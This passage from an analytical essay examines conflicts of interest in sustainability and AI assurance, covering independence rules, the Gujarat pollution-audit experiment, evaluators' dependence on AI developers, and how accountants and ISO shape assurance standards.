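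Attackers cause a different problem, because they don't choose their requests at random. A failure that affects one request in 100,000 would rarely appear in ordinary use or in a provider's sample, but someone who discovers the right wording can trigger it repeatedly and share that wording with others. The provider therefore also needs skilled testers who search for weaknesses. If they find none, the formula can't be used to calculate how much confidence that should give.

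Financial auditors don't rely on sampling alone either. The PCAOB notes that the levels of sampling risk accepted in other fields may not suit an audit, because an audit combines many related tests and sources of evidence. An AI provider could likewise accept a smaller sample of conversations if it had also tested the filter that blocks leaks and examined the bank's records of past incidents. But the audit risk model multiplies the risks, which assumes they are independent. If the filter is a copy of the chatbot's model, the same unusual request could cause both to fail, and the true risk would be higher than the calculated risk.

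## Advising and auditing the same client

Calculations of the amount of testing needed for an engagement assume that the provider wants to find problems and will report them. A provider that depends on the client for income may prefer to do neither. This conflict of interest is strongest when the provider also sells the client advice, but it exists even when the provider sells no advice, because the client usually chooses and pays the provider.

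### How a provider becomes biased

The food manufacturer's managers hire the provider, agree on its fee and decide whether to hire it again next year. If the provider finds that the emissions table omits a factory, it will embarrass those managers. The provider therefore has a reason to accept their explanation for the omission too readily, or to decide that the error falls just below the threshold for a material misstatement.

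Selling advice to an assurance client can lead to self-review, where the provider checks its own work. If the provider's consultants built the client's emissions spreadsheet and used an outdated conversion factor, the assurance team has to tell the client that the consultants caused the error, and the client might want its money back. The team may also miss the error because it trusts its colleagues and doesn't check their work.

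Advice can compromise a provider even when it is unrelated to the figures the provider checks. A firm that helps the manufacturer buy other companies doesn't have to check that work when it reviews the sustainability report, but its fees still depend on the managers' goodwill. A rule that only bans self-review doesn't address this.

A client can also shop for opinions before it appoints a firm. The manufacturer could ask several firms whether it may leave untraceable wheat out of its "responsibly sourced" percentage. If each firm independently has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing, asking three gives a 1 − 0.7³ = 66 per cent chance that at least one will agree, and asking five gives an 83 per cent chance. The firm that gets the job may sincerely believe its answer, but the others still learn that they lose work by giving strict answers.

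### What an honest report can cost

Suppose a provider earns £0.4 million a year from a client for assurance and £1.6 million for advice, and expects to keep both for five years. It has found a serious error that the client refuses to correct. If it gives an adverse conclusion, it has a 50 per cent chance of losing the client. If it gives a false clean conclusion, it has a 5 per cent chance of being caught.

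The fees at stake are 5 × £2 million = £10 million, so honesty costs the provider an average of £5 million. For a purely self-interested provider, the penalty for a false report has to satisfy:

penalty × chance of being caught > fees at stake × chance of losing the client

With these numbers, the penalty must exceed £5 million ÷ 0.05 = £100 million. If the law bars the provider from selling advice to this client, the provider risks losing only 5 × £0.4 million = £2 million. Honesty then costs it £1 million on average, so a penalty above £20 million is enough.

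"Penalty" here includes fines, damages and the business lost when other clients leave after a scandal. The calculation uses fees, although a provider cares about profit. If the provider keeps a quarter of its fees as profit, the two thresholds fall to £25 million and £5 million, but the advice still makes the necessary penalty five times as large.

Most providers aren't purely self-interested, and many would report the error whatever the consequences. But the partner in charge may have a stronger incentive to keep the client than the firm does. A client worth £2 million a year hardly matters to a firm with billions in revenue, but it could be most of one partner's business.

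### The EU's ban on advisory services

EU law bars an audit firm from selling certain services to a "public-interest entity", such as a listed company or a bank, while it assures that entity's sustainability report. According to Better Regulation's *Article 25c Prohibited non-audit services* (2023), the ban also applies to other firms in the provider's network and covers services to the client's parent company and its subsidiaries in the EU.

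The banned services come from a list that the EU wrote in 2014 for financial auditors. They include bookkeeping, valuations, some legal services, work for the internal audit department and taking part in the client's management decisions. The sustainability ban leaves out two items on the original list, tax and payroll services. A firm that assures only the sustainability report could therefore earn large fees from tax advice.

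If the provider signs off a 2027 report in March 2028, the ban runs from 1 January 2027 until the sign-off. It starts a year earlier, on 1 January 2026, for the design of certain internal controls and information systems. The earlier start makes sense because a control designed in 2026 will probably still be producing figures in 2027.

ICAEW notes that providers from outside the audit profession have to meet equivalent ethical requirements. But the ban presumably doesn't cover companies that the EU released from compulsory reporting in 2026 and that still buy assurance voluntarily.

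### The international ethics standards

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes the accounting profession's code of ethics. Its *Technical Overview* (2025) explains the new International Ethics Standards for Sustainability Assurance (IESSA), which apply to information for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. A company whose financial year is the calendar year will publish its first report under the new rules in 2028, covering 2027. Assurance providers can wait until July 2028 to apply the independence rules for work at suppliers and other companies in a client's value chain.

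IESBA wrote the standards for engineering firms and certifiers as well as accountants, and modelled them on the rules for financial audits. The strictest independence rules cover information that a company prepares under a general reporting framework and either must report by law or publishes to help investors and others make decisions. For other sustainability engagements, accountants must follow a separate part of the code, but IESBA only encourages other providers to follow it.

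Under the strict rules, no provider may take on management responsibilities for a client. If the client is a public-interest entity, the provider also can't sell it any service that might lead to self-review. Some rules specifically cover sustainability data services and advice on forward-looking information, such as a net-zero plan. Building the manufacturer's spreadsheet would therefore disqualify the consultants' firm if the manufacturer were a listed company. A firm could still earn large fees from advice that doesn't affect the sustainability information, unless another rule forbids that service.

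IESSA also describes pressure that a provider must resist. For example, a client might press the provider to change the scope so that the client's practices look better, or not to ask about the assumptions behind a strategy. These rules are harder to enforce than a list of banned services because the pressure may be only an informal remark.

The standards bind providers only where a country or professional body adopts them. IESBA's web page *Sustainability Reporting and Assurance* lists ten jurisdictions that had adopted them as of June 2026, including Australia, India and the United Kingdom. Ten more were in the process of adopting them, including China and Japan, and another twenty were considering it, including Germany and the United States. Jurisdictions can also write their own independence rules, as California has.

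### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that a provider's incentives affect its reports comes from pollution audits in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with Gujarat's environmental regulator. Plants there with a high potential to pollute must have an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. Under the normal system, the plant chooses and pays the auditor.

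Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that this system produced unreliable information. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced "back-checks" on a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least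 accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to plants under the normal system, without warning the auditors. At these plants, auditors had reported 93 per cent of readings for particulates (dust and soot in boiler smoke) as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the engineers' readings exceeded it. A suspicious 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

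The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but didn't end them. For particulates, 39 per cent of the auditors' readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained by better firms joining the experiment. Much of the bias in Gujarat responded to a change in incentives. Duflo and colleagues cite an argument by the psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If the bias were entirely of that kind, even very large penalties might not help.

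Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of harsh penalties because the regulator reserves these for large violations. A few very high readings at plants under the normal system account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance.

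Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and accept a bribe, and without random assignment, an auditor could still win clients through a reputation for leniency.

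The experiment changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, so it did not test a ban on advising audit clients. It also took place in a system where fabrication was common, and reforms might achieve less in a market where most providers already do the work they report.

### Who pays factory auditors

Supply-chain audits provide a larger but less conclusive dataset. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers. One large auditing company carried out all of them to check whether the suppliers followed the codes of conduct set by the brands they supplied.

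Auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did (about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5). They reported 4 per cent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the same supplier before. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors may look for the problems they already know about, or may come to share the managers' point of view.

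The analysis controls for lasting differences between factories and for the tendency of repeat audits to find fewer violations. But nobody decided at random who would pay, and the researchers had no back-checks to show how many violations existed. If buyers asked factories to pay once conditions had improved, auditors would find fewer violations even without bias. Interviews suggested that buyers didn't decide who would pay on that basis.

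The effect is small compared with the one in Gujarat. One possible reason is that even an auditor paid by the factory had to satisfy the brands, which wanted to know about violations and could stop using an auditing company that missed too many.

Audit teams also reported more violations when their best-trained member had taken more courses, about 0.14 more for each course. Five additional courses were associated with a slightly larger difference than a change in who paid for the audit. A brand that wants stricter audits may need to ask about the auditors' skills as well as who pays them.

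The study didn't examine auditors who also sell advice. The closest evidence it cites is a 2013 study of vehicle emissions tests, in which Lamar Pierce and Michael Toffel found that testers were more lenient when they had profitable opportunities to sell other services. A garage that tests a driver's car and hopes to repair it next year has much the same conflict of interest as a firm that hopes to advise the client it assures.

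### When managers shape the assurance

Managers can influence an assurance provider without threatening its fees. They define the scope, arrange the interviews and comment on the draft, and the provider may come to see its work as a service to managers. Farooq and de Villiers found this managerial capture in Australia and New Zealand.

Amanda Ball, David Owen and Rob Gray described the problem in 2000, when they examined outside verifiers' statements in leading British environmental reports. The verifiers tended to focus on the companies' management systems rather than their environmental performance, which made the statements more useful to managers than to outsiders. Research of this kind relies on published statements and interviews, so it can show how capture works but not how many wrong figures providers let through because of it.

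Capture is harder to prohibit than advice, because a provider has to talk to managers and should let them correct factual errors in its draft. The manufacturer's energy manager might truthfully explain that a meter was broken in June, or might persuade the provider to describe a missing factory as a "boundary adjustment", and a record of the provider's meetings wouldn't show which had happened.

### The Brumadinho dam

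On 25 January 2019, a dam at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. The mining company Vale had used the dam to store waste. In 2018, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certifier, had declared the dam stable. This was a safety inspection, not assurance of a sustainability report, but Vale chose and paid the inspector, just as companies choose and pay those who assure their sustainability reports.

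According to Brazilian prosecutors, Vale turned to TÜV SÜD after another engineering firm, Tractebel, was unwilling to declare the dam stable. Investigators also obtained a May 2018 email in which a TÜV SÜD engineer worried that the dam would fail the test and that Vale would press the firm to sign anyway.

Whether the dam passed depended on the threshold the firm chose. Engineers express a dam's stability as a safety factor, the ratio of the forces holding it up to those pushing it towards collapse. TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09. Experts whom Vale had consulted recommended at least 1.3, but TÜV SÜD applied a threshold of 1.05, so the dam passed.

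In January 2020 prosecutors charged 16 people from the two companies with homicide. They alleged that TÜV SÜD had signed to protect its other business with Vale. Both companies denied wrongdoing. If the prosecutors are right, the case combines opinion shopping with dependence on future fees. It can't show how often inspectors give in to such pressure, because refusals to sign are rarely reported.

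### One firm for both audits

Accounting firms reply that working for a client in more than one role gives them useful knowledge. This argument is strongest when one firm audits both the financial statements and the sustainability report, because neither job involves advice and neither team prepares the information that the other checks.

Suppose the manufacturer describes a chemical spill as minor in its sustainability report but sets aside £30 million in its accounts to clean up the site. A firm that checks both documents would probably notice the contradiction. IESSA also requires a sustainability provider that finds a suspected breach of the law to tell the client's financial auditor if both belong to the same firm, unless the law forbids disclosure. If the auditor is from another firm, the provider only has to consider telling it.

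IESBA decided not to restrict firms from auditing both a client's financial reporting and its sustainability reporting. It reasoned that doing both helps to integrate the two and doesn't threaten independence. It does have rules on fee disclosure and on how long the same people may work for one client. Its reasoning is an argument from a standard-setter for accountants rather than evidence.

There is some evidence that firms gain useful knowledge from doing both jobs. Lorenzo Dal Maso, Gerald Lobo and colleagues found in 2020 that financial auditors were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business if their firm also assured the client's sustainability report. They attributed this to knowledge passing between the two teams. If the extra fees had simply made auditors more lenient, we would expect fewer warnings. But companies chose their own providers, so those that chose one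 firm for both jobs may have differed in other ways. The finding is also about the quality of the financial audit, so it can't show that the sustainability figures were more accurate.

The combination also puts more money at stake. If the provider in the earlier example had a £3 million financial audit instead of the advice, it would risk £3.4 million a year by giving an adverse conclusion on sustainability. With the same probabilities, the penalty for a false report would have to exceed £170 million. That probably exaggerates the problem, because EU law doesn't let a company dismiss its financial auditor over a disagreement about accounting treatment. If the chance of losing the client were 10 per cent instead of 50, the threshold would be £34 million, which is still higher than the £20 million for a provider that sells only sustainability assurance.

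Quick and Yalçin's experiment suggests that professional readers don't mind when a firm advises and audits the same client, but the analysts in the experiment could not tell which firm would have found more errors.

### AI evaluators who depend on developers

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, warn that AI audits could repeat the failures of ESG audits, including auditors being compromised by who selects and pays them. They also point out that people may call a hired consultant a "third party" even though its contract with the company gives it a financial interest. For evaluators of frontier models, financial interest may not be the main problem.

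METR takes no funding from frontier developers, but it can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer lets it. A certifier with thousands of clients can risk offending one of them, but an evaluator that loses access to one of the six companies in the White House accord loses a large part of its field. An evaluator's staff may also value access because it gives them early knowledge of the most capable models and lets them do research that nobody outside could do.

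Developers can also control what evaluators publish. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its algorithms and managed the publication of the results. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicting accounts that followed as an example of how a company can manipulate a consultant's work. Brundage and colleagues note that readers can rarely tell from published information about AI assessments whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

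An agreement can keep even the relationship secret. Epoch AI, a research group, built the FrontierMath benchmark with money from OpenAI, which also had access to most of the problems. Epoch's contract prevented it from disclosing the funding until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Some mathematicians had already written problems for the benchmark without knowing who was paying. Readers of earlier publications about the benchmark couldn't take the connection into account, though this doesn't mean that o3's score was wrong.

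Apollo's agreement with OpenAI deals with part of this problem, since OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But the work lasts only four months, and OpenAI will decide whether to invite Apollo back. If OpenAI really did consider buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, Goodfire may have had more at stake than Apollo. The prospect of a sale that large could influence a firm's owners far more than any assurance fee.

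### Firms that sell AI advice and AI assurance

Many companies that use AI need help writing policies, listing their AI systems and deciding how to test them before they are ready for assurance. The large accounting firms sell this kind of advice as well as assurance, so a bank could ask one firm to design its AI controls and later to report on whether they work. Desai describes an evaluator that does both for the same client and also agrees to a narrow scope. Desai's firm would benefit from rules that excluded such competitors, but the same objection led the EU to restrict the advice that firms can give their assurance clients.

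Certifiers already have a stricter rule. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, a certifier can't also consult on them. A firm accredited to certify against ISO 42001 therefore shouldn't write a client's AI policies. A specialist that tests models without accreditation isn't bound by such a rule unless it adopts one, and the White House accord doesn't define independence.

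Assurance is also harder to separate from advice for AI models than for emissions. When a provider tells the manufacturer that a factory is missing from its spreadsheet, the correction is obvious. When an evaluator finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer will want to know how to block it, and the evaluator may be the best source of advice. If the developer adopts the evaluator's suggestion, the evaluator will be testing its own work when it assesses the next version.

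The Illinois Act makes auditors more likely to end up judging their own advice, because it requires them to recommend improvements. Suppose an auditor recommends in 2028 that a developer add a second filter for questions about dangerous viruses. If the same auditor returns in 2029, it may be reluctant to report that the filter does little good. The auditor could avoid part of this problem by describing the weakness and leaving the developer to design the remedy. If the auditor helped with the design, another evaluator could test that safeguard.

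### Remedies

The earlier example offers a rough way to compare the proposed remedies. In each case below, the chance of losing the client is 50 per cent, and the table gives the penalty needed to deter a false report.

| Arrangement | Fees at stake | Chance of catching a false report | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the provider, advice allowed | £10m | 5% | £100m |
| Client chooses the provider, advice barred | £2m | 5% | £20m |
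| Client chooses the provider, advice allowed, more back-checks | £10m | 20% | £25m |
| Client chooses the provider, advice barred, more back-checks | £2m | 20% | £5m |
| Outside body appoints and pays the provider, advice allowed | £8m | 5% | £80m |
| Outside body appoints and pays the provider, advice barred | £0 | 5% | £0 |

In this example, having someone other than the client appoint the provider achieves little if the provider can still sell the client £1.6 million of advice a year. Better detection helps almost as much as a ban on advice, and the two together reduce the necessary penalty to a twentieth of the original. The last row is too optimistic, because a client could still offer a bribe or a job.

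A ban on advising assurance clients is the simplest remedy to enforce, since a regulator can check invoices. But it reduces the choice of providers, and large companies may already have few to choose from. A more radical solution is to split assurance and consulting into separate firms. EY planned to do this worldwide but abandoned the plan in 2023 after opposition from within its American business. Britain's audit regulator has instead had the largest firms run their audit practices separately from the rest of the business. This changes partners' incentives, but the audit practice still shares a brand and owners with the rest of the firm.

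Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. These would make an auditor less likely to go easy on a future employer. But so few people can test frontier models that a long ban on all such moves could leave auditors without enough staff. A narrower rule could bar former Anthropic employees from auditing Anthropic but let them audit other companies. They would still need to disclose any shares they held, because someone with Anthropic shares might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI.

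Rotating providers every few years limits their familiarity with the client, and the factory data suggest that new auditors find slightly more problems. Rotation also reduces the fees at stake, since a provider in its last year has no future assurance fees to lose. But the provider may hope to sell the client advice as soon as its term ends. In the example, that would put five years of advisory fees (£8 million) at stake and raise the necessary penalty to £80 million. Requiring the provider to wait three years before advising the client would reduce the penalty to £32 million.

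Gujarat's experience shows the risk of relying on rotation alone. Before the experiment, the state limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Auditors still fabricated readings on a large scale. A plant that had to change its auditor could choose another lenient one, and the new auditor knew that nobody was likely to check its figures.

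For frontier AI, frequent rotation would also waste scarce knowledge. A new evaluator might need months to understand a developer's training methods and internal tools, and by then the model could be out of date. Rotating the person in charge while keeping the firm would lose less of this knowledge, but the firm would still have a financial interest in keeping the client.

**Pooled fees and outside appointment** come closest to what worked in Gujarat. The companies being examined would pay a levy, which a regulator or independent body would use to appoint providers at fixed fees. The Gujarat researchers raised the money for their pool themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether companies would accept a levy. Setting the fee is also difficult, because providers will cut corners if it is too low and compete for the appointing body's favour if it is too high.

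Brundage and colleagues want developers, auditors and governments to explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop for a more favourable auditor. Standard terms could come first, because they don't require anyone to set up a pool. They might guarantee, for example, a minimum period of access and the auditor's right to say publicly that it has withdrawn.

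A pool would work differently with six developers and a few qualified evaluators than with 473 factories. Random assignment could send a biosecurity specialist to check a company's defences against hackers, so the appointing body would have to match skills to tasks. Back-checks seem more practical. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model, and a regulator could compare the results. But a developer that neither chose nor paid its auditor could still delay access, withhold documents or offer a weaker version of the model. Plants in Gujarat risked closure if they failed to submit an audit, whereas the accord sets no penalty for a developer that obstructs one.

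## Who writes the assurance standards

Accountants wrote most of the testing and independence standards that assurance providers now follow, and their firms compete for the work those standards govern. They may write rules that suit their firms, but they may also know better than outsiders what goes wrong in an engagement. Other professions wrote rival standards for sustainability assurance, which makes it easier to see what the accountants chose to require. In AI assurance, the companies being assessed are also helping to write the standards.

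### The rival sustainability standards

AccountAbility's assurance standard, AA1000AS, came out of a movement that wanted companies to answer to everyone they affect, including workers and neighbours. The provider judges how well the company follows four principles: inclusivity (giving those people a say), materiality (identifying the topics that matter most), responsiveness (acting on them) and impact (measuring the company's effects). The provider looks only at the principles in a "Type 1" engagement, and also checks selected figures in a "Type 2" engagement.

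The accountants' standards, ISAE 3000 and ISAE 3410, are used to check whether the information a company reports contains a material misstatement. Engineers and certifiers have their own standard for emissions, ISO 14064-3, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. *Using the same assurance methodology for sustainability and financial reporting* (Runyon, 2024) describes who tends to use each standard.

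| | AA1000AS | ISAE 3000 and ISAE 3410 | ISO 14064-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | AccountAbility, 2003 | IAASB, 2003 and 2012 | ISO, 2006 |
| Typical providers | Sustainability specialists, especially in Asia and South America | Accounting firms, mainly outside the United States | Engineering firms and certifiers |
| Intended users | Everyone the company affects | Readers of the report, often investors | Regulators, customers and others who need an emissions figure |
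| What the provider judges | Whether the company follows the four principles and, in Type 2, whether selected figures are reliable | Whether the information follows the criteria | Whether the emissions statement is materially correct |
| Levels | Moderate and high | Limited and reasonable | Limited and reasonable |

Suppose people living near one of the food manufacturer's factories have complained for years about the smell, and the sustainability report never mentions it. A provider using AA1000AS should ask how the company listened to its neighbours, and could report the omission as a failure of inclusivity. A provider hired under ISAE 3410 to check the emissions table could give a clean conclusion without speaking to the neighbours. But an investor who only wants to know whether the company emitted 107,000 tonnes would learn more from the second provider.

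Providers' statements reflected this difference. O'Dwyer and Owen (2005) found that accountants wrote cautious statements, mostly about the accuracy of the data, while consultants were more willing to evaluate the company's performance and strategy. The consultants' comments could be more useful to the public, but a provider that comments on strategy every year can easily become an adviser.

Udaya Nanayakkara, AccountAbility's acting head of standards, told Runyon that new regulation seemed to recognise only the standards used by finance professionals. He recommended using AA1000AS alongside the accountants' standard, ISAE 3000. AccountAbility has a commercial interest here, because providers need a licence from it to use AA1000AS.

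### From proposal to ISSA 5000

In 2022 the IAASB asked a number of organisations whether they wanted a new international standard for sustainability assurance. Its *Basis for Conclusions* (2024) lists securities and audit regulators, the European Commission and the Global Reporting Initiative, which writes reporting standards. It also lists two bodies that represented accounting networks, the Forum of Firms and a committee of the largest networks. The list, which may not be complete, doesn't include AccountAbility, ISO or any association of engineering firms or certifiers.

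The board approved the project in September 2022 and published a draft on 2 August 2023, with public comments open until 1 December. In its explanation of the draft, the IAASB (2023) ruled out extensions because it was working to an accelerated timetable. Four months gives an accounting network with a permanent technical department plenty of time to respond, but it may be too short for a small consultancy whose experts are busy with client work.

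The IAASB received 143 responses to its sustainability draft. Its draft on how auditors should assess whether a company can stay in business, published the same year, attracted 78, according to a briefing by the Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB, 2024), which supervises the IAASB. Accounting networks such as BDO commented on the sustainability draft, as did the Basel Committee of banking supervisors and international bodies of insurance, securities and audit regulators. The World Federation of Exchanges was generally happy with the draft but asked for clearer explanations of some key concepts. The IAASB also held eight round tables and surveyed people who don't usually respond to its consultations, though only 36 completed the survey.

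The board changed its draft of ISSA 5000 in response to some of the comments. The draft had left greenhouse gas statements under ISAE 3410 whenever the provider gave a separate conclusion on them. Respondents pointed out that the work in a limited assurance engagement would depend on which standard applied, even if the emissions figures were identical. The final version therefore covers all sustainability information, including greenhouse gas statements. The board also removed "economic" and "cultural" matters from its definition of sustainability and added governance, because respondents wanted the definition to match the usual meaning of ESG.

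All 18 board members voted for the final text, about two years after the project began. The new standard still has competitors. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has proposed its own sustainability sections for the standards that American accountants follow, and providers can still use the AccountAbility and ISO standards where the law allows.

### What openness to other professions means

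The IAASB wanted every kind of provider to be able to use ISSA 5000. But the draft required providers to follow the accountants' code of ethics and ISQM 1, the accountants' standard for managing quality within a firm, or other rules "at least as demanding". Respondents asked who would decide whether other rules were demanding enough, and some doubted that other professions had any such rules. Several groups suggested requiring everyone to follow the accountants' rules.

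The board refused, saying this would defeat the purpose of a standard for all providers and that some countries hadn't adopted these rules for all their financial auditors either. It also considered letting each firm decide whether its own rules were demanding enough, but dropped the idea because firms might apply the test inconsistently. In the final version, an "appropriate authority" must decide. This can be a regulator, a national standard-setter, an oversight body or an accreditation organisation that a public authority recognises.

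Suppose an accredited engineering firm has verified the food manufacturer's emissions under ISO 14064-3 for ten years. If an appropriate authority in its country accepts the accreditation rules as equivalent to the accountants' rules, the firm can use ISSA 5000 without changing much. If no authority has considered the question, then regardless of its technical experience, the firm must adopt the accountants' rules or stay with the ISO standard, which the law may not accept.

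Adopting the accountants' rules may also cost an engineering firm much more per client than it costs an accounting firm. Say the necessary quality system, with its training, monitoring and independence checks, costs £300,000 a year to run. An engineering firm with 20 assurance clients would pay £15,000 per client, or a quarter of a £60,000 fee. An accounting firm with 600 audit and assurance clients would pay £500 per client, and would need the system for its financial audits anyway.

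These invented figures show how a neutral rule can favour the firms that already follow it, but they don't show that the rule is wrong. A quality system that catches careless work before publication is valuable to readers, even if some firms can afford it more easily than others. The board also made the test of equivalence somewhat easier to meet by accepting other professions' rules that cover the same subjects and achieve the same aims as ISQM 1, even if they don't match it clause by clause.

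Mark Babington, a member of the accountants' ethics board, IESBA, described another doubt about outsiders in the published panel discussion *Who Will Provide Assurance for ESG Reports* (Babington, Hodge and colleagues, 2025). Someone at IESBA's round tables had asked whether people who are passionate about protecting the climate can be independent. The question is reasonable, but it could also apply to a firm whose other departments depend on fees from large emitters.

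### Who sat on the board and who paid

Regulators had worried about accountants' influence on the IAASB well before it started work on ISSA 5000. In 2017 the Monitoring Group, a committee of international regulators, pointed out that IFAC, the accountants' federation, ran the nominations process and supported the board financially, and that many board members came from audit firms and professional bodies. It feared that this undermined confidence in the standards, even if nobody had done anything improper.

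The regulators then secured changes. The PIOB took over nominations, and in 2023 the board moved from IFAC to a separate foundation, which still depended heavily on money from the profession. The board that approved ISSA 5000 included people from large accounting firms, academics, and people with experience in regulation and public-sector auditing. One member, the South African accounting professor Warren Maroun, took part in the same panel as Babington. Maura Hodge of KPMG, who was also on the panel, said that she was involved in standard-setting from the firm's side and that clients had been moving their assurance from other providers to KPMG.

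The PIOB (2024) certified that it had overseen the development of ISSA 5000 throughout, and it published the issues it raised. This is more scrutiny than most technical standards get. An overseer that attends meetings and reads papers can tell whether the board considered an objection. It is less likely to notice when engineers or local residents who might have objected didn't know about the consultation.

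### Evidence of accountants' influence

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits spread by changing what they examine. An organisation creates records and control systems that an auditor can check, and the auditor concentrates on those instead of the underlying activity. In an article on environmental auditing the same year, he described how accountants could claim a place in a scientific field by presenting the work as mainly requiring general audit skills, with scientists in a supporting role.

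Hodge said that at KPMG, ordinary auditors with some additional training could do 80 to 90 per cent of sustainability assurance work, while specialists in climate, water or pollution did the rest. This may divide the hours efficiently, but the specialists' share could include the hardest judgments, such as whether an emissions model is suitable, so it doesn't follow that auditors can deal with 80 to 90 per cent of the risk.

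Brendan O'Dwyer, David Owen and Jeffrey Unerman studied a large accounting firm from the inside in 2011 and found that its sustainability team had to convince clients, outside readers and the firm's own risk department that the new service was worthwhile. Some practitioners wanted to write more informative statements, but the risk department was wary of wording that might expose the firm to claims. Cautious statements may therefore have come from fear of lawsuits as much as from any plan to control the market. In 2015, Paul Andon, Clinton Free and O'Dwyer described accountants' attempts to "annex" new audit spaces, stressing the obstacles the accountants met and how they had to adapt.

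Studies of comment letters provide more systematic evidence of who takes part in standard-setting. Ann Jorissen and colleagues examined letters sent between 1995 and 2007 to the board that writes international accounting standards, and found that investors and other users of accounts wrote far fewer than companies and accountants. Each investor gains only a little from a better standard, whereas a large accounting firm may use it in thousands of engagements. The number of letters doesn't measure how much each group influenced the final standards.

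For ISSA 5000, the dispute over equivalent rules is more informative. The board rejected both the option that would have helped accounting firms most, requiring everyone to follow their rules, and the option that would have helped newcomers most, letting each firm assess itself. The result still makes the accountants' rules the benchmark for everyone else.

If ISSA 5000 mainly protects accountants, their share of the work should rise after it takes effect, without an improvement in accuracy. It is too early to test this because the standard is only now coming into force. Accountants' worldwide share hardly changed between 2021 and 2024, and the countries where they do nearly all the work reached that position under older standards. National laws and the use of annual reports probably explain more of accountants' success so far than the wording of any international standard.

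### ISO's standards for AI management

A joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. National standards bodies send experts to the committee and vote on the result. The experts' employers usually pay for their time, so a technology company or certifier can take part more easily than a charity or a university department.

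ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers. It adds to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, for example by specifying what auditors need to know about AI and how to calculate audit time. Certification had already started before it was published. American accreditors had approved Sensiba as a certifier in May 2025, for example. Accreditors could rely on general rules, but companies were buying certificates before the committee had finished the rules specific to auditing AI. Sustainability assurance developed in a similar order.

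Certifiers had good reasons to want a standard so similar to those they already worked with. BSI is in a particularly strong position because it helps write ISO standards as Britain's national standards body and also sells certification against them. It keeps the two activities separate, but both benefit when a standard becomes popular.

### The accountants and AIUC

The AICPA's joint offering with the start-up AIUC combines the criteria that the AICPA writes for SOC 2 reports with AIUC-1, the standard that AIUC writes for AI agents. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

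Accountants have said openly that they want to help write the rules. A report by the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart, summarised by New York State's society of accountants (NYSSCPA, 2025), urged accountants to help develop criteria and assurance requirements for AI. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, argues that auditors' independence and professional standards set them apart from other providers. Accountants made similar arguments about sustainability. The arguments are stronger for checking controls than for testing AI agents, where accountants have no comparable record.

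The AICPA's consultations seem to attract a fairly narrow group. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* reports that the institute received 23 responses to proposed changes in the standards that accountants follow for SOC 2 and similar engagements. Of the ten respondents it names, seven are accounting firms, including BDO, whose international network had also commented on the ISSA 5000 draft. Two are federal audit bodies, and one represents the state boards that regulate accountants. None of the ten is a company that relies on SOC 2 reports when it buys software, though the other 13 may include some.

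In October 2026 the AICPA opened a separate consultation on the SOC 2 criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The consultation runs until mid-January 2027. Software buyers have more reason to respond to this one because the criteria determine which controls an accountant examines.

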